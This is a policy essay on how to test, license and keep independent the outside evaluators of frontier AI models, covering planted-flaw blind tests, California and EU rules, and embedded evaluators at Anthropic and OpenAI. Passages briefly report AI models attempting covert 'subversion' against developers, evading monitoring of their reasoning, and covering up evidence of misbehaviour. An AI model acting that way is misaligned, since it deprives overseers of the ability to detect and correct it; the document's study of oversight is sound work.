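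### How an evaluator could cheat in a blind test

AuditBench was built to compare tools, and using it unchanged to license evaluators would be a mistake. Because its list of 14 behaviours is public, an evaluator could name ten at random for every model, without examining the models, and be right 71 per cent of the time (10/14), which is better than the agent did with its best tool.

An examiner should therefore keep the flaws secret, allow fewer guesses and include some models with no planted flaw, so that false alarms count against the evaluator. Sound models are hard to supply, however. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their base model had quirks of its own. Someone has to check unexpected answers, because an evaluator might otherwise lose marks for reporting a real problem that the examiner did not plant.

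An evaluator might also send its best staff to the exam and its worst to Ardley. The authority could make this harder by mixing test models with ordinary work so that staff do not know which job is the exam, but developers would need to cooperate.

More seriously, planted flaws may differ from the flaws that matter. Sheshadri and colleagues note that flaws planted through narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop gradually over a model's whole training. A good score is therefore evidence that an evaluator can find flaws like those in the exam, but somewhat weaker evidence that the evaluator can find other kinds.

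### What ten out of ten proves

If an evaluator finds all the flaws in ten test models, the result supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a detection rate of only about 74 per cent or more. With a true detection rate of p, and each model treated as a separate trial, the chance of a perfect score is p¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.74. An evaluator with a 74 per cent detection rate would miss about one flaw in four.

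If the evaluator finds nine of the ten, the figure falls to about 61 per cent. It would need 29 successes out of 29 to support a rate of 90 per cent, and 59 out of 59 to support 95 per cent. A team that spent three days on each model, as in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, would need 177 working days, or more than eight months, to test 59 models. Finding all 14 behaviours in AuditBench would support a rate of about 81 per cent. Its 56 models cannot count as 56 separate trials, because each behaviour appears in four of them.

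A small test like the original experiment can establish little. If its three successful teams were a random sample of teams with full access, three successes out of three would support only the conclusion that at least about 37 per cent of such teams would succeed, and only for that one flaw.

Short tests are better at identifying bad evaluators than excellent ones. An evaluator that finds three flaws out of ten very probably has a detection rate below about 61 per cent, and a regulator could reasonably refuse to license it. But a perfect score would not prove that an evaluator was excellent, so a ten-model exam is best used as a minimum requirement, with results from later exams added to the evaluator's record.

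### What the law requires

Few current rules test skill directly. The table compares four of these rules with the White House Accord, a voluntary document that several companies signed in September 2026.

| Measure | Who chooses or approves the evaluator | Competence required | Audit compulsory? | Legal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | A state agency registers it | It must disclose its certifications and procedures | No | The auditor may offer audits that the law covers |
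| California SB 813 | A state agency designates it | Expertise in AI risks and how to measure them | No | A court may take the audit into account |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Expertise in the risk and skill in testing models | Usually, for companies that sign | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
| White House Accord | The company | No regulator checks it | No | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The employer or its supplier | None beyond independence | Yes, for covered hiring tools | The employer may use the tool |

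#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, from 2029 nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs in order to comply with state law.

To register, an auditor submits its certifications, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. Mondaq's account mentions no exam or sample evaluation, so registration will be little evidence that an auditor is competent. The register will still make auditors easier to find and let the state punish violations by removing them. The law's rules on reports are more helpful for judging competence, because auditors must describe the limitations of each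 audit and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, so someone can later check whether they did the work properly.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Applicants must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill described IVOs as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model went beyond the legal minimum.

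What counts as demonstrating expertise is still undecided. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to set up the register. The agency could require blind tests, and now would be a good time, before any organisation has a designation to protect.

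It will also have to decide how much earlier work to accept. SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplication by letting companies reuse similar audits, and Mondaq gives ISO 42001 as an example of a framework that might qualify after a comparison of the requirements. Reusing audits would save money, but an audit of Ardley's management should not replace a test of Tern, for the reasons given above.

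Neither law requires developers to get an audit. The incentive is that in a lawsuit over harm from a model, having had an SB 813 audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq, the meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If a thief used Tern to break into a hospital's network, Ardley could point to its audit. The hospital's lawyers could presumably reply that the audit was poor, so the auditor's competence might matter more in court than it does in the register.

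#### The November 2026 recommendations

The executive order also asked for advice on stronger laws. The agency consulted the experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and published its report in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

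The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would be much better than a register, because an evaluator that lost its skill could also lose its business. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that IVOs themselves would turn the state's standards into testing procedures. They would therefore have to do more than the laboratories in the FIPS program, which follow a published procedure. But a weak IVO could write a weak test and present it as the state's standard, so the state would need its own experts to review the procedures.

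None of this is law, and the legislature would have to pass it.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act itself does not require developers to hire outsiders to do this. But companies that sign the Act's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as their own staff.

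Under the Code, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, and technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable security and agree to protect confidential information. The Code's examples of qualifications for evaluation teams generally include a relevant doctorate, recognised publications, and having developed a widely used evaluation method. These are mostly credentials, with some track record, and they are a sensible minimum, but a person could have all of them and still do badly at finding a flaw planted as a test.

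The Code lets a company do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe with respect to the same risk. The second is when it looks for qualified evaluators early and cannot find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The shortage of evaluators makes the second exception understandable, but a company may also get no qualified applicants because it offers too little time or access. The Commission should check what the company offered before accepting that there are no suitable evaluators.

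Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that follow it can use it to show they comply with the Act. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, in which case the developer does not choose the evaluators.

#### The White House Accord

The government cannot enforce the Accord signatories' promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, so no authority can reject a company's chosen evaluator for lacking skill. Companies can still hire a good evaluator, and some signatories already work with METR. But the Accord gives outsiders no way to tell those companies from one that hires the cheapest evaluator.

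### What happened when New York City required audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The law is a useful test case for AI safety laws because it makes audits compulsory but defines its main terms loosely.

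The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.75 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio. Auditors must be independent of the tool, but they don't need a licence or experience, and they don't have to pass an exam.

The biggest gap is in deciding who has to comply. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who says that managers merely look at the score can decide that the law does not apply.

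For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. Outsiders could not tell whether the other 373 had broken the law by not posting an audit, since some may have used no covered tool.

City officials did not do much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in roughly two years, which is unsurprising because job applicants rarely know what software ranked them.

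The Comptroller's result was in effect an unplanned blind test of the inspectors. Two teams examined the same companies, and one found at least 17 times as many possible violations as the other. A state that makes AI audits compulsory should expect similar differences between evaluators and check for them, for instance by giving a sample of finished audits to a second team.

The law should also not let companies decide whether it covers them. If it applied only to models that pose a "substantial" risk, Ardley could privately conclude that Tern does not. A public threshold that officials can check, such as the amount of computing power used in training, is cruder but much harder to dispute.

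### Would credentials shut out outsiders?

Critics of licensing reasonably worry that it favours established evaluators, who tend to help write the rules and can comply more easily than newcomers because they already have lawyers and contracts. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Some signatories would benefit from fewer competitors. This doesn't make them wrong, but a regulator should not leave the criteria to them.

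Adan and colleagues provide evidence that the field is already closed in a less visible way. They distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, funding and access to models. They looked at 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and at three joint tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes. Kenya is the only African country among the ten members listed in the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

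Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. They also translated and labelled test data in Kiswahili and contributed to the analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three tests, while the institutes that led the tests ran models each time. Among the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control what it ran on had partial independence at most.

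The study relies on published documents and a small sample, and Adan and colleagues concede that the division of work does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. Still, it identifies a danger for any competence scheme. If applicants must already own powerful computers or have contracts with developers, the scheme will measure their resources instead of their skill. The Kenyan team probably knew more than anyone in London about how a scam in Kiswahili works, but a licence based on equipment would not take that knowledge into account.

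Blind tests are better for outsiders than credentials or track records. A graduate student who finds nine of ten planted flaws has shown more competence than a large firm that finds four. The cost of taking part is still an obstacle, but a state could reduce it by hosting the test models. The November recommendations include funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. Giving applicants time on CalCompute to take the exam would be a good use of that money.

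Licences can also be narrow. An accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 already lists the kinds of test it covers, and an AI licence could do the same. A small team might qualify to test for fraud in Kiswahili without expertise in biological weapons, and a larger evaluator could then hire that team for that part of an audit.

Most importantly, people should need a licence to sign a certificate but not to look for flaws. AB 1405 seems to allow this, because it covers audits of what a company needs to comply with state law, and a student who publishes a new way to get hacking instructions out of Tern is probably not conducting one. Before the ban on unregistered audits begins in 2029, the Government Operations Agency should say explicitly that such work is not covered, because a student threatened by Ardley's lawyers may not want to go to court to find out whether the law applies.

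## How evaluators are kept independent

An evaluator skilled enough to find every flaw in Tern may still leave some unreported if it wants Ardley's business next year. It can do this without lying, by testing the features least likely to fail, agreeing to a deadline that is too short, or choosing the milder of two defensible wordings. The bank that reads the certificate would not notice any of these choices.

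Ardley can pressure its evaluator by paying it, choosing a more lenient one next time, cutting off access to the model, insisting on approving the report, or offering jobs to the evaluator's best staff. An evaluator protected from one of these pressures may still be exposed to the others, so a law that only tells evaluators to be independent does little to make them so.

### Who pays

METR runs on donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to ETV Bharat. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Donors had pledged roughly $71 million by August, which METR plans to spend on risk assessments, incident investigations, tests of monitoring systems and other work. With that much funding, METR could probably survive the loss of any one developer's goodwill.

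METR accepts free model access and tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR acknowledged in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that companies had also given it computing credits. If a developer withdrew this support, METR would not go bankrupt, but its research would slow.

Donations also have drawbacks. Donors may have strong opinions about AI, or own shares in AI companies, so readers need to know who they are. Donors are also unlikely to pay for routine checks of every chat model that a bank might buy. If a state makes audits compulsory, developers will probably have to pay for them, an assumption behind California's proposed surcharge on auditors' fees. The best evidence on whether developers can pay auditors without making them dependent comes from pollution control.

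### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its dirtier factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Under the original rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 of these factories. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

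In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid all auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also sent technicians to plants under the old system to find out what the auditors there should have reported. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gases, but the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where someone inventing a reading would be likely to put it.

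Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. This effect is modest, equivalent to moving a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if pollution followed a bell curve. But it came only from changing the auditors' incentives, since the pollution limits and the penalties for exceeding them stayed the same.

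Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants in the new system got random assignment, pooled payment and re-checks together, so it is not possible to tell from the experiment how much each change contributed.

### What would carry over to AI developers

Pooled payment would be the easiest part to copy. Ardley and its rivals could pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training, and a public agency could pay evaluators from it. The fee would have to cover a thorough evaluation, since a low fee would encourage evaluators to rush no matter who paid it.

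Random assignment would probably achieve less than it did in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors. There are only a few leading AI developers, so an evaluator assigned to Ardley this year will probably work with it again soon, or want access to its models for research in the meantime. If only two teams can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, choosing between them at random would do little to reduce Ardley's influence. Changing evaluators often would also waste the kind of familiarity with a company's methods that METR has built up over several reviews of Anthropic. Assigning evaluators at random for a few years at a time would be a sensible compromise.

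Re-checking a result is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where a technician could put a probe into the same chimney a few days later and compare the two readings. Two competent evaluators of Tern can disagree without either being lenient, and Ardley may have changed Tern between their evaluations. An agency could require Ardley to keep a frozen copy of the version tested, and could ask a second team whether the first team's conclusions followed from its records.

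Because there are few developers, an agency could re-check a large share of evaluations. If it re-checked one in five, and a re-check exposed a lenient report half the time, it would catch a lenient evaluator only 10 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.5). To deter leniency, the penalty would then have to exceed ten times what the evaluator gained by it. If the agency re-checked every evaluation, a penalty of just over twice the gain would be enough.

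Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, so accurate reports gave factory owners a reason to reduce pollution. An accurate report on Tern would have much less effect if no regulator could act on it, as under the White House Accord.

### Should developers choose among licensed verifiers?

Andrew Freedman of Fathom wants governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and let developers choose among them. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy analyst Keller Scholl, describes and criticises the plan. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes. A developer that opted in would need a certificate from a licensed IVO and would get partial protection from lawsuits in return. An IVO that failed to ensure the outcomes could lose its licence.

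Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" about safety from the coercive choices that politics involves. Competition is also supposed to give IVOs a reason to invent better tests, which a government department might be slow to do. The plan resembles one that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023, except that theirs would also let the verifier impose meaningful penalties on the developer. Scholl complains that Fathom's version lacks this power, which leaves an IVO with little leverage beyond threatening to drop a paying client.

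His main objection is that IVOs would compete to be quick and cheap, as he says credit-rating agencies did before the crash of 2008. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient agency. The government recognized the agencies, as it would IVOs, but a strict agency would still have lost market share at once, while the penalties for lenient ones came years later and never threatened their survival. Standard & Poor's, for example, paid nearly $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle American claims over its ratings.

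Shopping around is a problem even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose there are five licensed evaluators, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing to certify a dangerous version of Tern. If Ardley can try them one after another and publish only a favourable result, its chance of getting a certificate is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming they judge independently. If an agency assigns it one evaluator, the chance is 20 per cent. A rule that made Ardley disclose every evaluator it approached would also help.

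Scholl adds that customers may not demand strict verification. People who buy a building want a strict fire code because a fire could harm them, but a bank loses little if a thief uses Tern to attack a hospital. He also doubts that regulators would punish a large verifier. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron, which it had audited, collapsed, but governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. There are even fewer organisations that evaluate AI.

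Defenders of IVOs have good replies to the comparison with credit rating agencies. Nobody could prove the AAA ratings wrong until borrowers stopped paying, whereas a regulator can give an IVO a model with a planted flaw at any time and punish it the same month if it misses the flaw. The reward for a lenient certificate may also be smaller. Many investors could hold only highly rated securities, so an AAA rating was close to essential for selling them, but a Californian court only takes an SB 813 audit into account. However, a weak reward may not persuade many developers to take part.

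Random assignment is the obvious remedy, and Scholl acknowledges that people proposed it for the rating agencies. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to certain securities, but the final law required a study first and regulators never adopted the idea. Scholl objects that randomisation would destroy the competition that Fathom's plan relies on to improve tests. This seems too pessimistic, because a regulator could give a larger share of assignments to the evaluators that do best in blind tests. Evaluators would then compete on accuracy to win work from the regulator.

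One reader of Scholl's article accepted the comparison with rating agencies but thought IVOs would be worse off, because the agencies could at least have read all the loan records. No evaluator can inspect everything that happens inside a model. This limits evaluators' competence more than their independence, but it also makes leniency easier to excuse, since a lenient evaluator can always claim that the flaw was in a part nobody could see.

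Scholl is right that licensing verifiers would not remove their conflict of interest as long as developers choose them. Freedman's plan would be much stronger if the government that licensed the verifiers also assigned them to developers.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's three tiers

An evaluator with its own money still depends on the developer for access, and often for permission to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to loosen this control after the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow. He described the evaluators' access as "employee-like access".

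NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly asked developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

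Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator. First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in this tier so far.

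METR's six staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories. It fixed those categories in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

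Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture are off limits to evaluators. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal check, when the stakes justify it. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

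Anthropic also requires that evaluators own no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Inside METR, the six work separately, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects do not have access to what the team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR's other experts from checking the team's reasoning before publication.

The conditions may be harder to apply to other evaluators. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, a consultancy that has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. Accenture therefore has a reason to want Anthropic to do well, even if Faculty's tests are excellent.

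Anthropic compares the third tier to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gives it access under a voluntary agreement.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

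OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers had described in public. The leaders denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

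The researchers believe the stated reason for their firing was a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He suspected the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked intellectual property to safety organisations, which he denied. Wang warned that other employees would be afraid to work closely with outsiders.

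The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Few of them can have seen the evidence, and OpenAI has not published any. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI handled the dismissal badly, because an employee who gets no written reason cannot show that the reason is wrong.

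Whatever the truth, the case matters for evaluators because they depend on employees to tell them where to look. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with outsiders may answer only the questions an evaluator asks. A company could reduce this fear by putting in writing what staff may discuss with evaluators and having someone outside management review any dismissal that involves such a conversation. Private interviews, which METR had proposed, would also help.

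The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The following month, it named four organisations, including METR.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

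Apollo will send six people for four months to look for "subversion", meaning covert attempts by models to work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. It has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

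Goodfire's researchers will instead analyse the insides of models during training and help OpenAI find and fix problems, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It is probably useful, but if OpenAI directs it, Goodfire would be part of the first party under ISO/IEC's definitions.

Apollo's arrangement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic, because both evaluators will publish their own conclusions.

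| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Systems | Roughly what the company's risk teams can use | Selected models, data, records and monitoring systems |
| Staff | The company encourages them to share information | Apollo can speak freely only to pre-approved staff |
| Redactions | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence |
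| Disputing redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI may limit what Apollo sees for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property, but it cannot remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

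Suppose an engineer at Ardley tells the evaluator over lunch that someone switched off Tern's filter for a week in March. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could not publish this until it found the records or Ardley confirmed the claim. The rule helps keep rumors and mistakes out of the published findings. But to get confirmation, the evaluator may have to tell Ardley what its staff have said, so the engineer might reasonably prefer to keep quiet.

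Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the agreements in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She noted that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Access to Slack matters because evaluators can request a document only if they suspect it exists. An evaluator who could read staff discussions might have learned of the unauthorised messages that an OpenAI team noticed in May, but one who had only a list of approved contacts would have had to ask the right person.

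OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Korbak called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon quietly. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks only for independent assessments of safety controls. The agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, but they do not give assessors employee-like access, since an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without permission. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to what Amodei promised, though Anthropic's other evaluators have far weaker rights.

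### What METR could publish about Anthropic's research

METR's November report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how much a developer can withhold from readers, even when the evaluator is friendly and well funded. METR began the work under older terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, before the six METR staff were embedded at the company.

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not about particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

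METR depended on Anthropic for explanations as well as data. Two of the company's researchers met often with METR's team, collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring this kind of acceleration. Ignoring them would have been foolish, but whoever explains ambiguous evidence has a lot of influence over what an outsider concludes.

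METR estimated that progress in October 2026 was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Readers can partly check METR's figure of 1.9 against an earlier estimate from Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Outsiders cannot run those models to confirm their scores.

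The cause of the acceleration is harder to check and matters more. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace doubled, then without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate (2 − 0.8 × 1). If the true share were 30 per cent, the figure would be 1.7, and most of the acceleration would have ordinary causes. The share matters because better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI, in a way that hiring more people does not.

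METR discounted some of Anthropic's evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

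Anthropic cut some of the evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report, including the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might slow progress. METR published its conclusion that it had seen no convincing evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but added that its view had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident. Readers therefore have a tentative conclusion about one of the report's most important questions, without the reasons that would help them judge how much to trust it.

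They at least know roughly where the gaps are. A German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. It also includes METR's admission that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

The redactions also make it harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic to its own rules. After reading the report and Anthropic's safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would provide a separate analysis of where it stands against the policy. An outsider who wanted to decide between the two assessments would need much of the evidence that Anthropic removed.

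McCandlish's argument that the details could help other developers go faster is serious, and publishing all 100 pages might well have made the risk worse. But Anthropic could have shown the full report to more people without publishing it. A second evaluator or a government institute could read it in confidence and state publicly whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic for the report.

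METR published conclusions that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In a separate review released the same day, it wrote that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Earlier in the year, METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of a review of another Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences. Every evaluator should do the same, so that readers can see whether the criticism became milder after the company replied.

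### Who hires the evaluators next

Developers want to hire evaluators' staff and can pay them far more. Someone who hopes to work at Ardley next year has a reason to soften their criticism of Tern now, even if their current employer takes no money from Ardley and is free to publish.

A developer can also try to buy the evaluator. The Information, cited by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. An evaluator that might accept such an offer later has a large financial interest in staying on good terms with the developer. A rule against owning shares in the developer would not remove that interest.

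Financial auditing has a partial remedy in a 2002 US law, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. An AI scheme could go further and bar anyone who had evaluated Tern from joining Ardley within a year of the evaluation.

Such a ban could make hiring harder in a small field where evaluators already struggle to find qualified people. Researchers might avoid working for evaluators if it meant giving up a year of much higher pay. A less restrictive first step would be to require evaluators to disclose job offers and takeover talks as soon as they begin, and to remove anyone involved from work on that developer's models.

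## What an attestation can certify

A competent and independent evaluator still has to decide what it can truthfully sign. Ardley would like a certificate that Tern is safe, but nobody knows how to establish that, so the evaluator has to choose a narrower claim. From weakest to strongest, it might attest that:

1. Ardley followed its release procedure.
2. Tern got a stated result on a named test.
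3. Tern is able to break into an office network.
4. Tern is unable to break into an office network.
5. Tern's safeguards stop people from using it for break-ins.
6. The overall risk from Ardley's models is below a stated threshold.

Evaluators can already supply good evidence about procedures, test results and a model's demonstrated abilities. Their evidence that a model lacks an ability, or that its safeguards work, is only partial, and any conclusion about overall risk still depends heavily on judgement. But banks and governments mostly want to know about safeguards and risk.

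### Procedures and test results

To attest that Ardley followed its release procedure, an evaluator needs the written procedure, the records of the decision and interviews with the people who made it. The interviews matter because staff may have filled in the records afterwards. Compliance with the procedure is the weakest claim because the procedure itself may be bad.

To attest to a test result, the evaluator has to run the test, or rerun enough of it to trust Ardley's figures, and keep the logs. The logs may need protection from the model. According to its *Updates*, METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should treat the software that records models' actions as critical to security.

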